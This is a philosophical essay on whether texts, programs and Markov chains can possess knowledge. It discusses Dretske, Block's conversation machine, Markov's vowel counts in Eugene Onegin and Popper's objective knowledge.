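# Can a Book, a Program or a Markov Chain Have Knowledge?

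## What it would mean for a text or a Markov chain to know something

Knowledge, in the plainest use of the word, is something people have. Books, databases and computer programs store much of what people have found out, and people often speak as if these things had the knowledge themselves. They say that a library is full of knowledge, or that a pharmacy's computer "knows" which drugs not to mix. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take this, both in epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and in the philosophy of mind and language. The disagreement covers any text, meaning any stored string of symbols, whether printed, digital or generated by a machine, as well as statistical models that people build from texts. The Markov chain, a table of probabilities for what comes next given what is there now, is about the simplest such model. It makes a good test case because it can be small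 enough to print in full.

Suppose a farmer measures a well with a weighted rope and writes in a record book, "The well in the lower field is 31 metres deep." The sentence is true. The farmer tells nobody and dies, and the book sits unopened on a shelf. Who knows how deep the well is?

Suppose a farmer records the depth of his well in a book and dies without telling anyone. It seems that nobody now knows the depth, but his granddaughter can still learn it by reading the book. If the book burns first, she will have to measure the well again. The dispute is about what the book preserves and whether it counts as knowledge.

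### Conveying, containing and possessing

To convey knowledge is to pass it from someone who has it to someone who lacks it. To contain knowledge is to hold it as content, as the farm book seems to hold the depth of the well. To possess knowledge is to know something. Each of these can occur without the others. A woman who keeps a secret possesses knowledge without conveying it. A white cloth at her window can convey to a friend that the coast is clear, because she and the friend agreed on the signal, though nobody would say the cloth contains that message. The farm book conveys nothing while it is shut, but it still seems to contain something.

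The computer scientist Timothy Colburn, in *Information, Thought, and Knowledge*, observes that when one person informs another of a fact, the first seems to know it before the exchange and the second to know it after. With the farm book, only the first half of this has happened. The farmer knew what he wrote, but nobody else has read it, and by the time someone does, he will be long dead. Anyone who thinks texts only carry knowledge has to say where the knowledge is in the meantime, or else say that it is nowhere and that the granddaughter creates new knowledge when she reads the book.

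The noun "knowledge" has two uses. It can mean a person's state ("her knowledge of the valley died with her") or a body of content ("medical knowledge fills whole libraries"). The verb "know" lacks the second use, so nobody infers from the library example that libraries know medicine. When "knowledge" means content, the claim that a book contains knowledge may be close to trivial, but an argument for it is not yet an argument for the startling claim that a book possesses knowledge.

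### What knowing requires

The relevant kind of knowledge is knowing *that* something is so, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the traditional analysis has three conditions. A subject S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S has justification for believing that P. (The "tradition" is partly a fiction, as the same entry notes: it was mostly the critics of this analysis who spelled it out, in the 20th century.)

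Knowledge has to be true. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, since it isn't one. The farm book meets this condition because the well really is 31 metres deep. Something can be true without anyone knowing it. If someone flips a coin and never looks, it may be true that the coin landed heads even though nobody can tell.

A book plainly fails the belief condition. The condition requires outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to leaning towards one answer, and a book doesn't settle questions. It could contain "The well is 13 metres deep" on one page and a sentence giving a different depth on the facing page, and it would contain both in exactly the same way.

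The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses. The book seems to fail it even if the farmer also wrote down the method (the rope, the weight, two attempts with the same result). The page would then contain good reasons for believing the sentence, but epistemologists distinguish having good reason to believe something from basing a belief on that reason. Knowledge seems to require the second, and the book has no belief to base on the reasons it contains.

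Some philosophers replace justification with reliability. In the simplest version, S knows that P if P is true, S believes it, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wanted an account under which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things without sophisticated reasoning. Of the standard conditions, reliability is the most favorable to a book, because careful measuring and copying put true sentences into books at a high rate. But the process has to produce a belief, so a book still fails the belief condition.

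Most epistemologists think the three traditional conditions together are not enough for knowledge. In an example from the 8th-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, believes there is water at that spot, and by luck finds water there under a rock. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, but it matters little for the farm book, which already lacks a necessary condition, and adding another condition would not change that.

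In 1966 Colin Radford argued that knowledge does not require belief, which would help the case that a book can know something. In his example, Albert answers in a history quiz that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, so Radford concludes that he does not believe his answer. Yet Albert gets most of the other questions right, which suggests that he once learned the dates and still remembers them, so Radford holds that he knows. Critics reply either that Albert has a tacit belief or that so unsure an answer does not express knowledge. Even if Radford is right, his example gives little support to the claim that a book knows something, because the evidence that Albert knows is a run of correct answers, and a book answers nothing until somebody looks something up. A program that takes questions and returns answers is closer to Albert, so a conclusion about books does not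 automatically apply to programs.

It is also hard to avoid belief by choosing another definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) examines five definitions that philosophers have proposed, to ask what researchers mean by knowledge "contained" in a language model. Four of the five include belief. The exception treats knowledge as basic, with no simpler ingredients, and the paper translates it for machines as membership in a "knowledge bank". On the most extreme reading, a system knows whatever it outputs, and Fierro and colleagues object that this conflates assertion with knowledge. The objection is, if anything, stronger for print, because every misprint would count as something the book knows.

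### Information and borrowed meaning

A book that knows nothing may still contain information. Colburn argues that having information requires none of the three traditional conditions for knowledge, which are truth, belief and justification. An intelligence officer can have information about a planned attack even if an enemy planted the report and no attack is coming. A reader of *Crime and Punishment* has the information that Raskolnikov murdered the pawnbroker without believing that the murder took place. A follower of horoscopes may believe a stock market prediction that happens to come true, without having any justification for it.

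The first of these examples is disputable, since some would say that false information is not information at all. Colburn replies that the officer must have *something*, and that "information" is the word for it. This is a bit hasty, because what the officer has could just be called a false report. But the looser usage is common, and it does no harm as long as nobody assumes that information must be true.

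Colburn proposes that to have information is to entertain a proposition, meaning to have it before the mind and understand it. Information therefore requires a thinker, while data, such as ink or stored bits, does not. On this account, the closed farm book holds only data, and there is no information until the granddaughter reads it. Information in the statistical sense concerns how far one thing varies with another and needs no reader. An unread page can carry information in this sense but not in Colburn's, so whether a text "has information in it" depends on which sense is meant.

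Either way, we still have to explain how ink can be about a well. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, and 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) credits John Searle with dividing it into two sorts. A mind has original intentionality, or original meaning, through its own activity, while marks have derived meaning because of the minds or earlier texts they come from. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba." The ink is about Napoleon only because it serves as a sentence in a language whose users have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate them. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only insofar as people designed it for their own use. On this view, that would still be true if the encyclopedia were attached to a question-answering program, even if using it felt like talking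 to someone. Searle holds, in the opening summary of *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, that running a program is never by itself enough for intentionality.

A more mechanical example of derived meaning also comes from Dennett and Haugeland. An American vending machine enters an internal state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug also triggers Q, which the owners call a mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama, where an old quarter-balboa coin has the same weight and size, Q registers quarter-balboas, and an American quarter counts as the slug. Q's meaning changes because people use the machine for something different, even though nothing inside it has changed.

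This matters for the farm book, which has a past author and no present user. If derived meaning depends on current use, as the vending machine example suggests, the sentence about the well may have stopped meaning anything on the day the farmer died. If a history of meaningful use is enough, the sentence still means what the farmer meant by it. The distinction between original and derived meaning does not alone settle which view is right, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

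Not everyone accepts the distinction between original and derived meaning. Dennett and Haugeland call the case against artefacts a "persuasive theme" but add that "it is not really an argument". The approach they find most promising treats mental states as representations too, but denies that their meaning is original. If that is correct, derived meaning cannot disqualify a text from having knowledge, because it would disqualify human beings too.

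### Markov's count of *Eugene Onegin*

A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. A table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state for each present state, describes it completely. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov (1856–1922) developed the idea to settle a dispute with his rival Pavel Nekrasov, which Hayes (2013) recounts in *First Links in the Markov Chain*. Nekrasov had argued that crime statistics were evidence of free will. The statistics obey the law of large numbers (averages settle down as cases accumulate), and he believed the law holds only for independent events, so he concluded that the human acts behind the statistics must be independent and voluntary. Markov showed that the law also holds for many kinds of dependent events. In 1913 he presented a real example from Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*.

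Markov took the first 20,000 letters, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and classified each as a vowel or a consonant. He counted 8,638 vowels (about 43%) and 11,362 consonants. A vowel followed a vowel 1,104 times, and a consonant followed a consonant 3,827 times. Hayes calculates that if neighbouring letters were independent, there would have been about 3,731 double vowels, more than three times as many as Markov found.

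Dividing these counts gives the transition probabilities. Of the 8,638 vowels, 1,104 come just before another vowel, a share of 0.128. Of the 11,362 consonants, 7,535 come just before a vowel, a share of 0.663.

| Present letter | Next letter is a vowel | Next letter is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 0.128 | 0.872 |
| Consonant | 0.663 | 0.337 |

The overall share of vowels does not appear in the table, but it follows from it. Call the share *v*. A vowel can arrive after a vowel or after a consonant, so in the long run

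*v* = 0.128*v* + 0.663(1 − *v*),

and therefore *v* = 0.663 / 1.535 = 0.432. The same value emerges if one starts from a vowel and keeps applying the table. The chance of a vowel is 0.128 one letter later, 0.59 two letters later, 0.34 three letters later and 0.48 four letters later, swinging ever more narrowly around 0.432.

Markov also calculated how much the dependence between neighbouring letters shrinks the variance of the vowel count. For a table like this one, the factor is (1 + *d*) / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the difference between the two vowel probabilities. Here *d* is 0.128 − 0.663 = −0.535, which gives a factor of 0.303. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, recounted the same 76 stanzas in modern spelling and also got 0.303, which supports Markov's figures.

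*Mutual information* puts the strength of the dependence into a single number. It is how many bits of uncertainty about one thing are removed, on average, by learning another; one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an event with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Someone who knows only that 43.2% of letters are vowels has H(0.432) = 0.987 bits of uncertainty about whether a given letter is a vowel. Learning the previous letter's type reduces this to H(0.128) = 0.552 bits if it was a vowel and H(0.663) = 0.922 bits if it was a consonant. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.432 × 0.552 + 0.568 × 0.922 = 0.762 bits. The mutual information between neighbouring letters is therefore 0.987 − 0.762, or about 0.22 bits.

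### Does the table know anything about Russian?

The table arguably contains at least something about Russian. Hayes repeated the exercise on an English translation of the poem and found that a vowel followed a vowel with probability 0.175 and followed a consonant with probability 0.526, which lowers the mutual information to about 0.09 bits. So the entries vary with the language of the text. They also don't seem to be peculiar to Pushkin. In *Traces of the Mouth*, the historian of technology David Link applied Markov's analysis to randomly selected words and concluded that an author's individual style does not explain the randomness Markov observed. Link attributes the unusually small spread of the vowel counts to the physical limits of the human mouth. Markov, who wanted an example for his theorem, did not comment on what his findings meant for language.

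The 0.22 bits measure the dependence between neighbouring letters in the poem, not how much knowledge of Russian the table has. Knowledge must first of all be true, but swapping the labels "vowel" and "consonant" throughout the table would make it false of Russian without changing the mutual information.

The labels raise another difficulty. If the two states were renamed "rain" and "dry", the same four numbers would describe a climate in which wet days seldom come in pairs. The numbers are tied to Russian partly by the labels, which get their meaning from the people who use them, and partly by history, since Markov got the numbers by counting Russian letters and relabelling can't change that.

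Even with the labels fixed, whether the table is accurate depends on how one reads it. It accurately summarises neighbouring pairs in the sample, but it is wrong as a complete description of how vowels and consonants follow one another, because Russian spelling does not depend on the previous letter alone. The coefficients that Sabatini reports from Markov's paper imply that a third consonant follows two others with a probability of about 0.13, where the table has 0.337. A person who took the table as a complete description would be mistaken about Russian. The table itself is not mistaken, because it again lacks a belief, in this case about which reading is right. Someone who had memorised all four entries would also be unable to read a word of Pushkin, since Markov's analysis left out metre, rhyme and meaning.

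"Interpretation" can mean two different activities. One is reading symbols, as when someone takes "0.128" to be the chance that a vowel follows a vowel. The other is explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing knowledge to it. Suppose an engineer connects the table to a random-number generator, so that the device prints an endless string of V's and C's. An onlooker who notices that two V's rarely appear together might say the device knows that Russian avoids double vowels. The onlooker has not read the table and may not know it exists. A scholar can also decipher a forgotten table without ascribing knowledge to it.

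The second activity matters most to *interpretationism*, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. A printed table has no behaviour to explain. The printing device does, but we can explain all of it by saying that the device picks each letter with the probabilities in the table, and talk of what it knows adds nothing. This is less obvious for richer chains, such as n-gram models that choose each word based on the few words before it.

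### Four views

On the *conduit view*, texts and programs convey people's knowledge but have none themselves. The farmer knew the depth of the well and the granddaughter will know it, but the book only conveys it from one to the other. On the *objective-content view*, a text can contain knowledge whether or not anyone now knows what it says, so a closed book still contains knowledge. On the *use view*, information counts as knowledge only in a system that can act or reason on it, which excludes the book and Markov's table but could include some programs. On the *reader-relative view*, "knowledge in a text" means what a specified kind of reader could learn from it, so the farm book contains the depth of the well for anyone who reads the farmer's language and can tell which field is the lower one.

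These four views answer slightly different questions. A defender of the conduit view and a defender of the objective-content view can agree that the farm book does not know how deep the well is, but they disagree about whether any knowledge was left in the house after the farmer died.

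## The view that books and programs only carry knowledge between people

On the conduit view, the farm book is like a telephone line between the farmer and his granddaughter. Many people would say something like this if pressed, but the argument has no single canonical statement. One can assemble it from claims that different writers have defended:

1. Knowing that something is so requires believing it, or at least understanding it.
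2. A text neither believes nor understands anything.
3. The marks in a text mean something only because of the people who write and read them.
4. What the writer knew, together with the reader's skill, explains whatever the reader learns from the text.
5. Therefore the text conveys knowledge and possesses none.

(Michael Reddy's better-known "conduit metaphor" is a different claim, about how English speakers talk about communication.)

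Premise 1 is the belief condition from the traditional analysis of knowledge. *Knowing and Reading*, a chapter of *The Epistemology of Reading and Interpretation*, gives two reasons for it. First, a person who knows a fact must have it represented to her somehow, and belief provides that representation. Second, knowing involves a commitment. Someone who says "I know that it is raining, but I don't believe it" seems to take back what she has just claimed.

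The same chapter is the clearest source for premise 2, holding that only persons are proper subjects of knowledge and classing texts with sticks and stones. "This book contains knowledge" can then mean that the author communicates things she knows, or that readers can acquire what she meant to communicate. The chapter calls these writer's knowledge and reader's knowledge, and it allows no third kind that belongs to the text. The two match when a student learns what a textbook author meant to teach, and they differ when a reader is too tired to follow or mistakes a scientific paper for science fiction.

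Premise 3 draws on the idea of derived meaning, which Dennett and Haugeland illustrated with the printed sentence about Napoleon. The linguist Roy Harris defends a more radical version in his book *After Epistemology*, which Bade (2011) reviews under the same title. Harris argues that signs exist only in the circumstances in which they function as signs. A photograph is then not a repository of information, still less of knowledge, and smoke does not mean fire until someone takes it as a sign of fire. A conduit theorist cannot easily accept this, because if every reader makes knowledge afresh, as an orchestra makes music from a score, the book does not really convey what the farmer knew. The conduit theorist needs a milder premise, on which marks depend on people for their meaning but writer and reader can know the same fact.

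Premise 4 is the least secure. *Knowing and Reading* itself points out that a reader can learn things the writer never meant to communicate, such as that a newspaper article contains ninety words, or that a book about Bob Dylan's musicians has wrongly left out Mark Knopfler. A conduit theorist can reply that these are facts about the text, which people learn by examining it, as they would learn the weight of a stone. That reply is harder to apply to texts that yield truths about the world that no writer knew.

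The first two premises are enough to show that a text has no knowledge, whatever one thinks about meaning. The other two explain how a text can still be so useful to people who want knowledge.

### Dretske on information and belief

Dretske gives the most exact account of how a thing can carry knowledge onward without having any. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how far conditions at one place depend on conditions at another. That theory deals in averages, and Dretske wanted to say what a single signal tells us. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

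P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal and the background knowledge together make it certain that *s* is *F*, and the background knowledge alone does not. Say the granddaughter already knows that the well is either 13 or 31 metres deep, and damp has destroyed all but the last digit of the entry. If that digit is a 1, and the farmer's entries are reliable, the page carries the information that the well is 31 metres deep. For a visitor without her background knowledge, it carries much less.

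The certainty has to come from a lawful connection. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading does not depend on the temperature there. Likewise, a farmer who correctly guessed 31 would have written the same true sentence, but his page would carry no information about the depth of the well. Dretske also holds that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. Here he disagrees with Colburn, who allowed that a planted report can be information.

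For Dretske, knowledge is belief caused by information. In his example, a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes the listener believe that the friend has arrived, the listener knows it. If any knocking would have convinced him, he does not know it, because someone else could have been at the door. Similarly, for the granddaughter to gain knowledge from the book, the shapes of the digits must cause her belief. If she sees an entry but doesn't read it, and settles on 31 because it is her lucky number, the book has helped to cause a true belief without giving her knowledge.

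On this account, the farm book meets one of the two conditions for knowledge. It carries the information even while it is shut, and whether or not anyone can extract it, but it has no belief for the information to cause. *Knowing and Reading* applies Dretske's theory to texts in this way, holding that unread texts carry information but can yield knowledge only in the right recipient, which excludes stones, cats and people who don't know the language. Dretske had limited his definition to perceptual knowledge, and the chapter extends it to reading on the ground that reading involves sight, or touch for readers of braille. Dretske accepts that a driver can see from the fuel gauge that he is almost out of gas, and the granddaughter's case is not very different, even though she sees the ink and never the well.

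However, Dretske's theory does not support every premise. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals, though nobody made them as signs, and Dretske thinks there was information in the world before there were minds. Harris would deny this. Dretske does accept something like premise 3 for conventional symbols. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers gave it the function of carrying that information, so a blue patch in the wrong place can misrepresent the land. A conduit theorist who borrows from Dretske should therefore say that the *meaning* of a text depends on people, while the information it carries depends on how the marks got there. On this theory the writer need not have known anything, since a gauge that printed the depth of the well on paper could replace the farmer.

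### Copies of copies

Dretske requires a probability of 1, rather than, say, 0.95, partly so that information can survive copying. According to his *xerox principle*, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If a cousin copied the entry before the farm book burned, her copy carries information about the well, because it carries information about what was in the book, and the book carried information about the well. The cousin need not believe the entry or even understand it. In this way, knowledge can pass from one person to another through a long series of things that have no knowledge.

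With a lower threshold, the principle fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, each copy has a 0.91 chance of matching the one before, and later copyists never happen to undo an earlier mistake. The second copy then matches the original with a probability of 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, which is below the threshold even though each step was above it. Even if each copyist gets the figure right 99 times out of 100, the chance of a match with the original falls to about 0.90 after ten copies and 0.37 after a hundred.

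The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in his commentary *Probability and information*, objected that this kind of decay is what we should expect in the real world. He is surely right about how people copy things. Dretske defends the strict requirement by arguing that talk of information always takes some conditions as fixed. People who call a voltmeter accurate ignore the possibility that its spring could weaken, just as people who call a refrigerator empty ignore the air molecules in it. If every conceivable mishap counted, nothing would carry information.

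Dretske admits that which mishaps count is partly a pragmatic matter, and one could ask him whether the chance that the farmer misread his rope counts. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) argues that nobody can tighten the theory without bringing back some notion of justification, which Dretske had hoped to avoid. The conduit view doesn't depend on who is right, because a book has no beliefs.

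### A machine that answers from a store of conversations

Programs are a harder case than books because they give different answers to different questions, and Dretske's theory does not settle whether they can know things. He thinks a computer that could only pass along the information it received would be "merely a sophisticated transducer" and could not be said to recognise anything. But a program that identifies the letter A in many sizes and orientations has to discard those differences and respond to every version in the same way, and Dretske considers discarding information in this way essential to recognition. Showing that programs are conduits too requires a further argument, and the best-known material for it comes from the philosopher Ned Block.

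In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that could keep up a sensible conversation for an hour without having any intelligence. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He was attacking a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the version he considered, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

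Block's machine relies on the number of possible hour-long typed conversations being finite, since a person can type only so many sentences in an hour and English has a finite number of words. A very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers may imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and answer as she would. They record the list on tape. When a visitor types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the visitor types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is over.

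Block also describes a version in which the store is a tree. The programmers write one reply to each opening remark the visitor might make. Under each reply, they list every remark she might make next and write one reply to each. The machine then only has to follow the branch that matches what she types. If she had just ten possible remarks at every turn, a conversation in which she spoke three times would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 stored replies.

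The machine always responds sensibly, so the view Block was attacking would count it as intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies, and calls it "a conduit for intelligence". But the programmers, unlike a person at the other end of a radio, never hear the visitor's questions. They stored all the replies before the conversation began, so in this respect the machine is closer to a book than to a radio.

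Block's conclusion is about intelligence, but the conduit view requires a conclusion about knowledge. Block thinks the machine has no mental states. If he is right, it has no beliefs, and by premise 1 it does not know anything it prints.

Even so, not everything in the conversation comes from the programmers. Suppose the visitor types that her name is Rosa, and at the end of the hour the machine prints "Goodbye, Rosa." The programmers wrote a branch for every name, but they did not know who would come. The machine's position in the tree depends on what Rosa typed, so in Dretske's sense it carries information about what she typed. A conduit theorist can say that the machine is carrying Rosa's knowledge back to her. This seems a fair answer, but it means that some of what a program conveys comes from people other than its programmers.

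In a note, Block attributes his machine's lack of intelligence to its information processing, which is of the most elementary sort, and not to its replies having come from other people. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about through a cosmic accident, with no programmers. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine has no intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone with poetry that another man whispers to him.

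Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* puts more weight on origins. It is about consciousness rather than knowledge, and its example is a "Giant Lookup Table" of responses to everything a person might sense. Yudkowsky asks how the table got such improbable contents. If someone computed it from a specification of a human brain, it is like a cellphone, which produces speech about consciousness only because of whoever is on the other end of the line. If something picked it out of a bin of all possible tables because it matched a human brain, the consciousness was in whatever did the picking.

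Yudkowsky thinks that the matching table still wouldn't be conscious if someone had drawn it from the bin by chance, because there has "got to be more to it than inputs and outputs." Here he no longer relies on where the table came from. Tracing the contents of a text or program to their source can tell us whose knowledge it conveys, but Block and Yudkowsky both need a different argument to show that the text or program itself has none.

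### Whether the size of the tree matters

Nobody could build Block's machine. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, since only the visitor's 50 remarks create new branches, but it would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Yudkowsky considers shorter conversations, of twenty remarks with ten words each, and a vocabulary of only 850 words, which still allows 850²⁰⁰ conversations, or about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵.

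Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample can refute such a claim even if nobody could build it. He also suggests that the programmers could shrink the machine by restricting its vocabulary, or by combining a few trees with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist, which picked out key words such as "father" and returned a stock response.

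Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the proposal is ambiguous. If it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may not be intelligent. If it only requires postponing the explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine may count as intelligent.

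These replies work for Block's purpose, but the conduit view is a claim about actual programs. His machine shows that sensible answers do not guarantee thought. It gives no reason to believe that any real program works the same way, and the numbers are a strong reason to believe that a program that can converse freely for an hour does not. To decide whether such a program is only a conduit, one has to find out how it works.

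In a small enough domain, a program can either store its answers or calculate them. Yudkowsky's example is a program that multiplies numbers from 1 to 100. A programmer can store a table of 10,000 products or write a procedure that calculates each product on request. Both print 56 for 7 × 8. Somebody or something worked out every answer in the table before the user asked, whereas the procedure may produce an answer that nobody has worked out before.

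### Lovelace's claim and Turing's reply

The idea that machines return only what people put into them is much older than Block's example. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and that its role was to help us in "making available what we are already acquainted with" (quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Quotations Ada Lovelace*).

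The second of these claims is much stronger than the first. Anyone who has learned long multiplication knows how to order the calculation of 7,919 × 6,841, but hardly anyone is already acquainted with the answer, 54,173,879. Both claims are true of Block's machine, apart from details like Rosa's name, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Only the first is true of a machine that calculates. Lovelace qualified the second claim herself, adding in the longer quotation in Libarynth's *the analytical engine* that arranging mathematical truths for the engine would be likely to throw new light on the science itself.

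In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines can surprise people, because we do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as we learn it. He also questioned whether human beings have wholly new thoughts. His first point is a good answer to the stronger of Lovelace's claims, but it doesn't refute the conduit view. A machine can surprise programmers who did not know what it would print, but this doesn't show that the machine knew, since a die can also surprise the people who roll it.

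His second point is more troublesome. If all of a person's thoughts grow out of what other people taught her, a conduit theorist who credits a program's answers to its programmers might also have to credit the person's answers to her teachers.

### Pupils and memory traces

A schoolgirl learns from her teacher that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and she tells her little brother. The teacher's knowledge and the brother's grasp of English explain what he learns, so premise 4 is as true of the girl as it is of a book. But the girl knows where the Danube goes. If passing knowledge from one person to another were enough to show that the carrier has none, hardly anyone would know anything, since most of what people know came from somebody else. Tracing knowledge back to its source does not help the argument, because the farmer learned the depth of the well from the well itself, which has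 no knowledge.

The natural reply is that the schoolgirl understands what she repeats. She believes it, she can work out that a bottle thrown into the Danube might end up in the Black Sea, and she would be puzzled by a map on which the river ran into the Baltic. So premise 2 is false of her even though premise 4 is true. Block replies similarly to the objection that one could credit the intelligence of *any* machine to its designers. If engineers equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence it exhibits will be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. His tree machine is different because the programmers thought of the particular things it prints.

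This reply also allows that some people only carry knowledge. Block imagines someone who understands only English and has memorised responses in Chinese. Such a person could give a Chinese farmer excellent advice about wells without knowing any of it. He has a mind and knows many other things, but he knows the advice no better than a book does.

The difficulty with this view is that it depends on what understanding is. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, but he wishes he could say more about what that richness is. He points out that one can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition. This is reasonable, and it is about as clear that a closed book understands nothing as that a paper clip is not alive. The argument helps much less with a complicated program. Block does not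 think that such a program would be unintelligent just because it works differently from a brain, and he argues that Martians could be intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours.

Memory also tests this view. The granddaughter reads the entry on Monday and recalls the depth of the well on Friday because reading it left a memory trace, some lasting change in her brain. While she sleeps on Wednesday night, the trace links her earlier and later selves much as the page linked the farmer to her. If the page knows nothing because it only links people who know, the trace knows nothing either. Yet it seems clear that she still knows how deep the well is while she sleeps.

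A conduit theorist can agree that the trace knows nothing. The granddaughter knows, partly because she has the trace, but after the farmer's death nobody knows by having the page. Dretske's comparison between maps and brains supports this distinction. Map-makers assign blue ink its function, while a brain structure acquires its function when the creature learns something. The trace is also connected to the granddaughter's other beliefs. If someone offers her a 20-metre rope for the bucket, she can see that it is too short without looking anything up.

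But these are differences in what the stored information does, and for whom. A critic can ask whether a program that learned from experience, and used what it had stored to solve new problems, would still only carry knowledge between people. Premise 2 is only that texts lack belief and understanding, and extending it to such a program would require a separate argument.

### What writer and reader leave unexplained

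Another problem with premise 4 is that the farmer's knowledge and the granddaughter's reading skill do not fully explain how she learns the depth of the well. If the book had burned, he would still have known the depth and she would still be able to read, but she would not have learned the depth. A full explanation has to mention the page, and that the farmer would have written something different on it if the well had been shallower. So something from which she could learn the depth remained in the house after he died, and it wasn't in anyone's mind.

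A conduit theorist can accept this and say that what remained was information, or just a pattern of ink, and that calling it knowledge would explain nothing more. This appeal to simplicity is persuasive against someone who thinks that the book *knows* how deep the well is, because beliefs in the book would explain nothing that the ink doesn't already explain. It is less persuasive against someone who thinks that the book *contains* knowledge, in the sense in which libraries contain medical knowledge. She can accept the first three premises and the conclusion. She is saying that what the farmer found out can still be read in the book, which doesn't require the book to have beliefs.

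A book could be compared to a water tank between a pump and a tap. The pump explains how the water got into the tank and the tap explains how people get it out, but the tank still holds water in the meantime. A conduit theorist will prefer to compare the book to a telephone line, which carries a voice from one end to the other although there is no sound in the wire. The telephone line is the better comparison if knowledge exists only as a state of somebody's mind. If knowledge can also exist as content that nobody currently believes, a closed book is more like the tank, and none of the four premises rules out that possibility.

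## The view that stored information is itself knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge can exist as content that nobody believes. His late-1960s lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* argued for this and distinguished three "worlds". The first consists of physical objects and states, such as paper, ink and brains. The second consists of states of mind, including dispositions to act. The third consists of the contents of thoughts, such as theories, problems and arguments, and of what is in books and libraries. When the farmer recorded the depth of his well, the ink belonged to the first world and his belief to the second. The content of that belief, that the well is 31 metres deep, belonged to the third.

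In *Three Worlds*, a later lecture, Popper gives the example of the Bible. Its editions may look very different, but if they contain the same sequence of sentences, they are copies of the same book. The book can't be any particular copy, because it would still exist if someone burned that copy.

Plato also believed in a realm of ideas outside anyone's mind, but his was divine, unchanging and true. People produce Popper's third world, as spiders produce webs. It changes over time, and it contains false theories as well as true ones. It also has features that nobody planned. People invented the natural numbers, he says, but nobody decided which of them would be prime, so mathematicians had to discover the facts about primes. Published theories can likewise have consequences that nobody has noticed, and the information scientist Don Swanson later searched medical journals for some.

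Popper says his opponents usually regard books as expressions of mental states and as a means of producing similar states in other people. He thinks this position, which is close to the conduit view, leaves out most of what is important about science.

### Knowledge without a knower

Knowledge in the subjective sense is a state of mind or a disposition to behave in some way. Popper's example is "I know you are trying to provoke me, but I will not be provoked." Knowledge in the objective sense consists of theories, problems and arguments themselves. An examiner who certifies that a thesis is a significant contribution to knowledge uses the word in this sense, and isn't reporting what anyone believes.

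The word "thought" is ambiguous in the same way. The claim that Kant influenced the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer is partly about what went on in Brouwer's mind. But the claim that Brouwer's thoughts are incompatible with Bertrand Russell's is about the contents of two theories, which would be incompatible even if nobody had ever compared them.

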